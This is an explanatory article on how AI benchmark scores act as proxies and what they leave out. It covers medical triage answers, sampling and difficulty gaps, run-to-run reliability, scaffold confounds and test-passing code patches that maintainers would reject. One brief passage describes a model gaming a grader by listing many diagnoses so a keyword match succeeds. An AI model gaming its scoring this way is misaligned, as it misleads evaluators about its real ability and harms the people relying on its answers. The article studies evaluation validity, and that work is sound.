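# Proxy measures and what evaluation metrics leave out

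## How a quality becomes a score

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems judge them mostly by scores. A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) answers a set of maths problems or medical questions, and people treat the percentage it gets right as a measure of how good it is at mathematics or medicine. Evaluators call the quality they want to measure the *construct*. Mathematical reasoning, coding ability, helpfulness and sound medical judgement are all constructs, and nobody can measure any of them directly. Evaluators therefore use a *proxy measure*, something they can measure in the construct's place. In AI the usual proxy is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

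Any proxy leaves out some properties of the outputs it measures. Most of these don't matter, such as whether an answer opens with a greeting, but others matter a great deal to the person relying on the answer. Which properties are lost, and how much harm that does, depends on how the evaluators turned the construct into a number and how people use that number.

### The chain from construct to claim

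*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, outlines how evaluators turn a construct (which it calls a "phenomenon") into a task, score the task with a metric, and use the result to support a claim. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. Two more steps should be listed separately because information is lost in them too: producing the system's outputs and averaging the marks.

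A medical question shows what a score can leave out. Suppose a young woman with type 1 diabetes writes that she has been vomiting since the morning, is very thirsty, is breathing fast and deeply, and has fruity-smelling breath. The right diagnosis is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. It can be fatal and needs hospital treatment. Answer A names the condition, explains it, and tells her to go to an emergency department now. Answer B names the condition and explains it just as well, but doesn't tell her to get care. The scoring rule only compares the diagnosis with the one on file, so both answers get full marks.

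The urgent advice could have been lost well before that point, at the very start, when the evaluators defined the construct. If they chose "diagnostic knowledge", the definition excludes urgency, which is fine as long as everyone remembers the exclusion later. If they chose "safe advice to patients", answers A and B differ in the quality being evaluated, and any loss happens at a later step.

Then they choose tasks. An exam-style item that asks only for the most likely diagnosis gives the model no reason to add what the patient should do, so a model that would have told a real patient to hurry may leave this out. The choice of cases also affects the score. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 clinician-written cases under 16 different conditions and collected 960 responses.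 The tool under-triaged 52% of the cases that the reference standard classed as emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. These included patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, whom the tool directed to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. Ramaswamy told the same outlet that the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, so a benchmark with only those cases would probably have made it look much safer.

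Next the system produces its outputs under conditions the evaluators set. If the format is multiple choice, answers A and B are both recorded as the same letter. If the software keeps only the last line of each response, the advice may be lost before marking begins. A one-shot format also hides whether the model would have asked a question first. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice to patients, counts a request for more information as a separate action. Its main finding is that many models skip this step and treat a vague or incomplete description as sufficient.

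The scoring rule gives A and B identical marks, and the marks are then averaged. If a model gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right, it scores 80% whether the 20 misses were mild rashes or heart attacks. The problem is sharper in triage because errors can run in opposite directions. A model may miss fewer patients who need care but send more people to a doctor too early, or it may do the reverse. *CARE-Bench* rejects a single aggregate score for that reason.

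Last, someone makes a claim based on the score. "The model matched the reference diagnosis on 80% of these questions" becomes "the model diagnoses as well as a doctor", and then perhaps "the model gives good medical advice". The data are the same for all three claims. Bean and colleagues find a milder case in GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but have reservations about extending claims from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

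### Many answers, one number

In general, a scoring rule is a function *s*: *Y* → ℝ that assigns a number to each answer in *Y*, the set of all answers a system could give to a question. A right-or-wrong rule assigns only 0 or 1, but the number of possible answers is unlimited, so many answers must share a score. If *s*(A) = *s*(B), someone who has only the scores can't tell A from B.

Averaging scores over many questions does not solve this problem. Suppose one model always answers in the manner of A and another always in the manner of B, on *n* questions. Each model's average mark is (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*yᵢ*), where *yᵢ* is its answer to question *i*. Both models get the same average, median, error bars and rank, whether *n* is 10 or 10,000. A larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate of the average mark, but that average does not depend on urgency. In this example, urgency is an *unmeasured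 property*, meaning a feature of an output that matters to someone but cannot change its score.

A score that gave every distinct answer its own value would be no more useful than a list of the answers, so some answers have to share a score. This is a problem only when they differ in something that matters for the claim. Evaluators can then refine the rule, for instance by giving half a mark for the diagnosis and half for telling the patient to go to hospital. Answer A now gets 1 and answer B gets 0.5. But suppose a third answer names the condition and tells the woman to go to hospital, but also gives her the dangerous advice to skip her insulin because she isn't eating. It gets 1 too. Refining the rule reduces the number of answers that share a score, but there will always be more than one.

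Some medical benchmarks score what an answer leaves out. *IatroBench* (2026) grades "omission harm" on a scale from 0 to 4. On one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five repetitions, while the model listed as Opus averaged 0.0. A rule that checked only whether each model's statements were true might well have scored the two equally. A rule that scored only urgency would pass an answer that named the wrong disease but still got the patient to hospital in time, and a rule that scored only diagnosis would have the opposite gap.

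"Omission" can mean that an answer leaves something out, as answer B does with the urgent advice, or that a scoring rule doesn't measure something, as here with urgency. Either can happen without the other. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) can count models' omissions because its rubric (a written list of criteria for grading an output) includes the decisions that a clinician should have made. Across 30 models, in the phase when doctors order investigations, the rate of missing decisions was 33.4% and the rate of wrong ones was 0.3%. A scoring rule that only took marks off for wrong decisions would have missed the omissions. In the diagnosis phase the two rates were much closer, at 11.3% missing and 15.4% wrong, so the same rule would have misled less. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice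 Recommendations* (2026) includes error classes that closely resemble the error in answer B. In one, the model identifies the right condition and care setting but leaves out a required drug or a primary test. In another, it handles an urgent case as a routine clinic visit.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things like personality, which nobody can check directly. A test is valid only for particular claims. The diagnosis benchmark above may give good support to the claim that a model recognises common diseases from a description, but very poor support to the claim that patients can safely act on what the model tells them.

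Bean and colleagues borrow several kinds of validity evidence from the testing literature. Content validity requires the tasks to cover all the important aspects of the construct, and reading the diagnosis benchmark is enough to see that its tasks do not do this for "safe advice". Predictive validity is harder to check, because someone would have to find out whether models with higher scores get more patients to hospital in time. Discriminant validity is poor if the score correlates more closely with some other ability, such as reading long case histories, than with medical knowledge.

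### Three faults that are not omissions

A score can mislead for reasons unrelated to what the rule leaves out, such as a scoring error. If a model writes "DKA", the usual abbreviation for "diabetic ketoacidosis", and the answer key has only the full term, an exact-match program gives it zero. A person applying the rule by hand would have credited the answer, as its designers intended. Strict output formats can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers test their answer-parsing software and check whether a model's failures come from the format.

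Leakage, or contamination, is a different problem, in which the test questions or very similar ones were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Bean and colleagues think this is likely even when developers act in good faith, partly because years of work to improve scores on a popular benchmark tend to produce methods that suit that benchmark. Researchers can test for it by writing new questions of the same kind and checking whether the score falls. On GSM8K it fell significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

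Another problem is deliberate gaming. A model might list fifteen diseases so that a program searching the text for the right name is bound to find it. This works because the program ignores the fourteen wrong guesses, but an omission like that makes scores misleading even when nobody is gaming the metric. Answers A and B involve no marking mistake or leaked question, and the model that produced B may have been giving its ordinary best answer. If evaluators repaired the matching software, replaced every question and penalised long lists, A and B would still both get full marks.

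### When an incomplete score is good enough

Proxies are still useful. A program can mark thousands of diagnoses in minutes, using the same rule for every model, and anyone can repeat the test. Having a panel of physicians read every answer is slow and expensive. Leaving things out also makes the comparison manageable. And a score often gives some information about properties it doesn't measure. A model that can't recognise ketoacidosis is unlikely to give reliable advice about it, so a low diagnosis score is also evidence that its advice is unsafe. A high score is weaker evidence that the advice is safe, because recognising the disease is only part of advising the patient.

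The link may be quite strong in practice. Suppose that among today's models, nine in ten correct diagnoses come with the right advice on urgency. The diagnosis score is then a fair guide to both for someone who wants a rough picture of those models. But the nine-in-ten rate applies to those particular models, and nothing in the scoring rule keeps it at that level.

When people use a score only to describe a system, what it omits can do harm only by misleading them. When they use it to choose a system, the omission also affects which system gets used. Suppose a hospital picks the top scorer out of twenty diagnostic models. If several diagnose equally well, the score won't help the hospital find the one that tells patients to seek care urgently. A developer who repeatedly keeps the best-scoring trial version faces the same problem with each choice.

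Training on the score has a further effect because it changes the outputs themselves. A *reward* is a score that developers use to train a model, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Answers A and B receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model towards A. If training also includes a small pressure from elsewhere, such as a penalty for length, the sentence that sends the patient to hospital incurs a slight penalty and adds nothing to the diagnosis score, so training will tend to remove it. The diagnosis score can then hold steady or even rise while the share of answers containing that sentence falls from nine in ten to eight or five. The omitted property may instead improve along with the score, but formal results give conditions under which optimising a partial score damages what it leaves out.

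Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, described the McNamara fallacy in 1971 and named it after the US defense secretary who had followed the Vietnam War through statistics. In the wording quoted by Today in Science History, the fallacy is to measure only what is easy to quantify and leave out the rest, because it is hard to measure or is assumed to be unimportant or nonexistent. People can make this mistake without putting any pressure on the measure, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens under such pressure. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a half-joking footnote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He had noticed that equations for the demand for money were failing in most developed countries, and nearly always for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen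 as its indicator. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities.

Campbell's law dates from the same decade as Goodhart's. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought that, under normal teaching conditions, achievement tests could be valuable indicators of what pupils know.

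## What the choice of tasks and the averaging of results leave out

The Texarkana contractors could raise scores by teaching a few answers because a test contains only a small sample of what pupils are meant to know. Benchmark developers likewise pick a few hundred problems out of the many they could have used, and a model's ability on the others has no direct effect on its score. Averaging then loses more information by turning hundreds of results into one number.

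### How researchers choose tasks

Bean and colleagues checked how carefully developers draw this sample. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. One reviewer answered a standard set of questions about each paper's construct, tasks, metric and claims, and a second sorted the answers into categories for counting. The team reviewed 46 of the papers twice. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

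About 22% of the papers did not define the construct. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

Many developers mixed several sampling methods, so no single figure captures how many sampled representatively. Among all developers, 17.1% drew at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Another method, used by 55.2%, was to pick at least some items deliberately to cover a defined range, which can work well but depends on the picker's judgement. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

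Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition that many AI developers use as a benchmark, to show how tasks chosen for convenience can leave out relevant skills. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Even if every question is excellent, a model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

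The review ends with eight recommendations for developers:

1. Define the construct precisely, and state which aspects of it the benchmark excludes.
2. Measure only that construct, for example by testing separately whether models can produce the required output format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, using random or stratified sampling (sampling within each subgroup) where possible.
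4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for leaked questions and keeping some questions back.
6. Compare models statistically, and report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the construct.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity by explaining why these tasks and this metric support the claim.

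Nearly every paper in the review was weak in at least one area. The review covered only peer-reviewed conference papers, so its percentages may not apply to benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review.

### Gaps in difficulty

A benchmark can stay on topic and still have most of its questions at about the same difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places every question on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard). A benchmark with *n* questions is then a set of *n* points on that scale, each with weight 1/*n*. If *s*(*z*) is a model's chance of solving a question of difficulty *z*, its expected score is (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*zᵢ*). The score therefore depends on how difficult the questions are as well as on the model.

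Suppose two models both solve 95% of easy questions, but one solves 60% of hard questions and the other 30%. On a benchmark with 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, they score 91.5% and 88.5%, which looks like a near tie. For someone whose work is half hard questions, the scores would be 77.5% and 62.5%.

Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* solves question *i* is σ(*θⱼ* − *bᵢ*), where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *bᵢ* is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. This is better than counting failures, because a question that strong models fail is probably harder than one that only weak models fail. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different sizes, with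 up to 32 attempts per question. For benchmarks of *agents*, systems in which a language model takes actions such as browsing the web or editing files, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models.

They then calculate two diagnostics. One is the mismatch between the benchmark's spread of difficulty and the spread that the user cares about. It equals the average distance you would have to move the points along the scale to turn one spread into the other (the 1-Wasserstein distance). If nobody has specified a target, they use an even spread. By that standard, 10 of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of 0.10 or more. MATH-500, a popular set of maths problems, had 0.164, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, had 0.157. An uneven spread isn't a fault if it matches the intended use, but often nobody has said what that use is.

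The other diagnostic is the widest gap on the scale, where the benchmark has no questions. If training improves a model only within that gap, the benchmark score may not change, and Sun and colleagues prove that no number of repeat runs is guaranteed to reveal the improvement. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. Three of these were recent editions of AIME, which developers use to monitor training even though each has only 30 problems. Small benchmarks are bound to have gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 coding problems, also had one of 0.165.

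The paper also introduces BenchFill, a program that has a language model rewrite existing questions until one falls in a gap on the difficulty scale. Adding three new questions to each benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. This only helps with difficulty, so a maths benchmark could cover the whole scale evenly and still contain only algebra.

### Many benchmarks, few distinct measurements

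Supplementing a narrow benchmark with others may add less information than their number suggests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined this in several cases, including the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI platform Hugging Face that gave each model six benchmark scores. Across 4,576 models, those six scores behaved like roughly two independent ones.

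Standard methods split the variation in scores between models into independent directions. Sha and Zhao's "effective dimensionality" is 1/Σ *λᵢ*², where *λᵢ* is the share of the variation along direction *i*. It would be 6 if six directions shared the variation equally, and 1 if a single direction had all of it. On the leaderboard, the largest direction has 75.6% of the variation. That share alone would give 1/0.756², or about 1.75, and the small remaining shares lower the result to 1.7.

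Much of the overlap comes from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. Their rankings of the models have a correlation of 0.96, so a composite that includes both gives almost double weight to the same information. A benchmark's labels are a poor guide to how many different things it measures. MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores, which range from biology to economics, have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories that fall into seven groups. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but an effective dimensionality of 29. That figure overstates its breadth, since only eight or nine of its directions stand out from what random shuffling would produce, but it is still far broader than the other two.

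Biology and economics scores move together because today's models that do well in one subject also do well in the other. This doesn't mean that the questions test the same thing. If someone trained a model on biology alone, its two scores would diverge, even though the questions hadn't changed. Sha and Zhao therefore treat their number as an upper bound for a particular population of models and advise recalculating it as new models arrive.

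### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the problem of *underspecification* before the current generation of language models. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in other conditions. The developer may not know that there is a choice to make between these models.

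With language models, the "other conditions" can be as ordinary as a change of wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. They generated five paraphrases of each task and divided each model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, which let them compare models that differ in overall accuracy. The ratio varied substantially between models, though most models handled random tool failures and changes in data format well. A benchmark with one wording per task would not reveal this sensitivity to wording. Examiners have little reason to repeat a question in different words, so developers who borrow questions from human exams have to add the paraphrases themselves.

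### Two ways to score 80%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. One model always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20, while a second model has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 80%, but if they attempt every task five times, the first model solves 80% of the tasks all five times, and the second does so on about 33% (0.8⁵).

Counting tasks that a model solves at least once in five tries reverses the order. The steady model still gets 80%, while the erratic model gets 1 − 0.2⁵, which is over 99.9%. Evaluators use pass^k for the share of tasks solved on all *k* attempts and pass@k for the share solved on at least one.

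Which model is better depends on the use. If a program can easily check each answer, the erratic model is better, because its user can retry until an answer passes. If the model issues refunds without supervision, the steady one is usually safer, because its operator can find out which 20% of cases it gets wrong and send them to a person. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarking, argues that failures allow targeted fixes only when they occur on the same tasks from run to run.

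Here the marks from repeated runs are enough to tell the two models apart, and only averaging removes the difference, whereas the marks in the ketoacidosis example never contained any information about urgency. An evaluator who kept the result of each attempt can recover the difference from those records, but one who ran each task only once would need more runs.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, using GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, so the team kept only the other 26. They switched off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2*pᵢ* − 1)², where *pᵢ* is the share of attempts at task *i* that succeed. The steady model would score 1. The erratic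 model would score 0.36 with unlimited attempts, but about 0.49 on average with five, because small samples make a model look more consistent than it is.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. They tended to choose similar kinds of action between runs but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to reach a solution and so vary more between runs. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The models' confidence became a better guide to their average success rate, but on GAIA it got no better at separating solved tasks from failed ones, and in some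 of the newest models it got worse.

The evidence comes from two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and other set-ups might give different profiles. Outcome consistency can also mislead, since a model that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. The researchers wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy, so these measures should always be used alongside it.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Their separate safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, but this can also hide how severe the failures are. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits severe violations (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. The paper therefore also reports frequency and severity separately.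 On τ-bench, the newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### From these questions to others like them

When people report that a model is 80% accurate, they may mean that it gets 80% of the questions in a benchmark right, or that it would get about 80% of all similar questions right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. If *pᵢ* is a model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, benchmark accuracy is the average of *pᵢ* over the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average over the larger population of similar questions that the benchmark represents.

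A model's accuracy on a benchmark and its accuracy on the larger collection of tasks need different error bars. Suppose the benchmark's 100 tasks are a random sample from that collection. The steady model solves the same 80 tasks on every run, so one run is enough to determine its benchmark accuracy. Its accuracy on the whole collection is still uncertain, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, because another sample might have included 76 or 84 tasks that it can do. Reducing this error requires new tasks, not more runs of the same ones. If the erratic model has an 80% chance of solving each task in the collection, its first run also has a standard error of 4 points, but averaging 100 runs of the same benchmark reduces that to 0.4.

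Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical technique that AI evaluators seldom use. The technique estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability, and it separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. All the variation is between questions for the steady model and between attempts for the erratic one. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of this work, gives a real example that is similar but less extreme. A set of models averaged about 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results varied less between attempts and more between questions on the penguin problems than on the logic ones.

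The distinction can change the result of a comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, the data show that one model did better on these questions, but not that it is better at questions like them. The difficulty estimates were also only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned, which suggests that developers can't fill gaps in difficulty just by asking experts for harder questions.

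An error bar for generalized accuracy depends on the assumption that the benchmark's questions represent the larger population of questions, and Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of benchmarks. AIME problems use convenient numbers, so even a narrow error bar on an AIME score would describe performance only on similar problems, and would not cover arithmetic with large numbers.

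### The model and the software around it

A language model can't browse a website or update a database on its own. Developers wrap it in software, called a *scaffold* or *harness*, that carries out the commands it generates and may also retry failed steps or submit the final result. An agent's score measures the model and this software together, although leaderboards often list it under the model's name.

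Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme example in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent must collect trade records page by page from a simulated data service that produces errors and duplicates, then clean and submit them. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi (a model from Moonshot AI) both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold already handled the retries, page-turning, duplicates and submission that the benchmark was supposed to test.

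The scoring program also had a fault. It checked the submission's format and the agent's own log but never compared the records with the true ones, so a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. This is a problem with the scoring rule, like unit tests that pass code a project's maintainers would reject, but here each fault concealed the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the scaffold and the scorer separately and together, for seven models, with five runs of one task in each condition. The table shows four of the seven models. "Original scorer" means the faulty program, and "true records" means a score for how closely the submission matches the correct data.

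| Model | Scaffold in control, original scorer | Scaffold in control, true records | Model in control, original scorer | Model in control, true records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

When the scaffold is in control, all the models tie under either scorer because they submit identical files. When the models are in control but the scorer hasn't been repaired, their scores differ in misleading ways. Llama gets 0.523 for submissions that contain nothing correct, and GPT-5 scores lower than Claude although both models' submissions are perfect. Only the last column shows how well each model did the job.

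Averaging can hide large differences between runs, even with the repaired score. In a larger test with 50 runs per model, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's worst scored 0.787. Scores also don't show why a run failed. GPT-4o seemed to succeed or fail at random on the duplicates task, so the researchers ran it 30 more times and read the transcripts, which showed why some runs failed. In all 14 successful runs the model had at some point varied a request with the wrong page number, and in the 16 failures it never had.

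ComtradeBench is a small benchmark in one domain, and some of its lowest scores reflect failure at a clerical task rather than poor decisions. Llama, for instance, could fetch most of the records but submitted an empty file. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold on τ-bench, whose scorer passed their checks, moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. This result came from only 15 tasks per combination and wasn't statistically significant, so it is a reason to test scaffolds more widely but not yet a reliable estimate of how much they matter.

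A score that mostly reflects the scaffold can still be useful. A company that plans to use the ComtradeBench scaffold as it stands would learn that an expensive model does almost no better in it than a script. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the models are equally capable. Zhang and colleagues say developers can avoid this mistake by letting the model make the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test, or by labeling the result as the performance of the whole system.

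### When a narrow benchmark still ranks models correctly

A skewed sample of tasks often still ranks models correctly, and a defender of narrow benchmarks can argue that most users only want to know which model is better. If one model is more likely to succeed at every level of difficulty, no mix of easy and hard questions can reverse the expected order. A skewed sample can reverse it only if each model is better than the other at some kind of task.

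Sun and colleagues calculate how much a mismatch in difficulty can change one model's lead over another. Let *W* be the mismatch in difficulty between the benchmark and the target, and suppose the difference between the two models' success rates changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty. Then the lead on the benchmark differs from the lead on the target by at most *L* × *W*. For MATH-500 and a target with an even spread of difficulty, *W* is 0.164. If *L* is 0.5, the two leads can't differ by more than 8.2 percentage points, so a model with a ten-point lead on MATH-500 would also lead on the target, but a model with a three-point lead might not. Evaluators have to estimate *L* from results at different difficulties. The limit also applies only to difficulty, so it doesn't help if the benchmark leaves out a whole type of task.

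Sha and Zhao found that four of the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks are enough to reproduce the full ranking closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.943 (1 would mean an identical order). The agreement is weaker at the top, which is where people choosing a model look. When the researchers dropped MMLU-Pro, the correlation with the full ranking was still 0.946, but the leading model fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The model that led when all six benchmarks had equal weight ranked 441st in mathematics, and when the researchers weighted the benchmarks randomly, a different model came first in 38% of trials.

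The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the MATH benchmark and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about +0.5, largely because bigger models do better on both. Among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (a measure of size) in a selection of well-known models, the correlation was −0.68. Someone deciding whether to replace a small model with a much larger one could therefore use the maths score as a rough guide to reasoning on MuSR, but using it to choose between those 111 models would tend to lead to one that does worse on MuSR.

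## What the scoring rule leaves out

A scoring rule can give the same mark to outputs of very different quality, even when the tasks are well chosen and every attempt is recorded. Software is a good field for studying this because researchers can compare automatic test results with experienced programmers' assessments of the same code.

### How SWE-bench Verified marks a patch

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem started as an *issue*, a report of a bug or a missing feature. A programmer resolved it with a *pull request* (a proposed change to the project's code), which the project's maintainers accepted, or merged. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change, called a patch.

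OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark scores a model's patch. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the original code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken other features. The patch scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

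*Unit tests* are short programs that run one piece of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. They miss some faults because nobody wrote a test for them. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library. A contributor added a requested option that worked, but the change altered a public interface and could have broken other people's programs. A reviewer asked for a design that left the interface unchanged. The first version would have passed a test for the new option, but a test of the old interface could have caught the problem.

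Other faults don't affect the program's present behaviour, so no test of that behaviour can catch them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model had to send every warning message through one new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The user sees the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Under that project's acceptance criteria, this is a reason to refuse the patch.

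### None of 15 submissions was ready to merge

In August 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two kinds of grading in its *Research Update*. The researchers took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. Human maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests.

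One issue asked for a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several code points counts as one character. The original programmer's 26 test cases run the function on English, Hindi, Chinese and emoji strings and check what it returns. They don't check whether the function is documented or whether the agent wrote adequate tests of its own.

The agent passed all the human-written tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand to judge whether a maintainer could merge each one without substantial extra work. None was mergeable as it stood, including the four that had passed every test.

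| Type of failure | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

All 15 submissions had at least three of these faults. One of the four that passed the tests had a fault in its core functionality, which the tests were meant to check. In the rest of the table, passing submissions did about as badly as failing ones, so a pass gave little information about documentation or test coverage.

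The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. A passing submission might still save time, but much less than the word "solved" suggests. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each submission with the human solution, without asking the original programmers.

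Zero out of four is also weak evidence. Even if maintainers would accept 40% of submissions that pass the tests, they would reject all four about one time in eight (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The two projects also have stricter standards than most software projects, and the agent was basic. Telling it that it had forgotten the documentation might have fixed that fault with little effort.

### Maintainers review 296 AI pull requests

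METR addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from, although they may sometimes have guessed. It asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

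Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. So METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. If the same model passes the tests on 70% of issues, the gap between its test score and its acceptance rate is 36 points before the adjustment and 20 after it.

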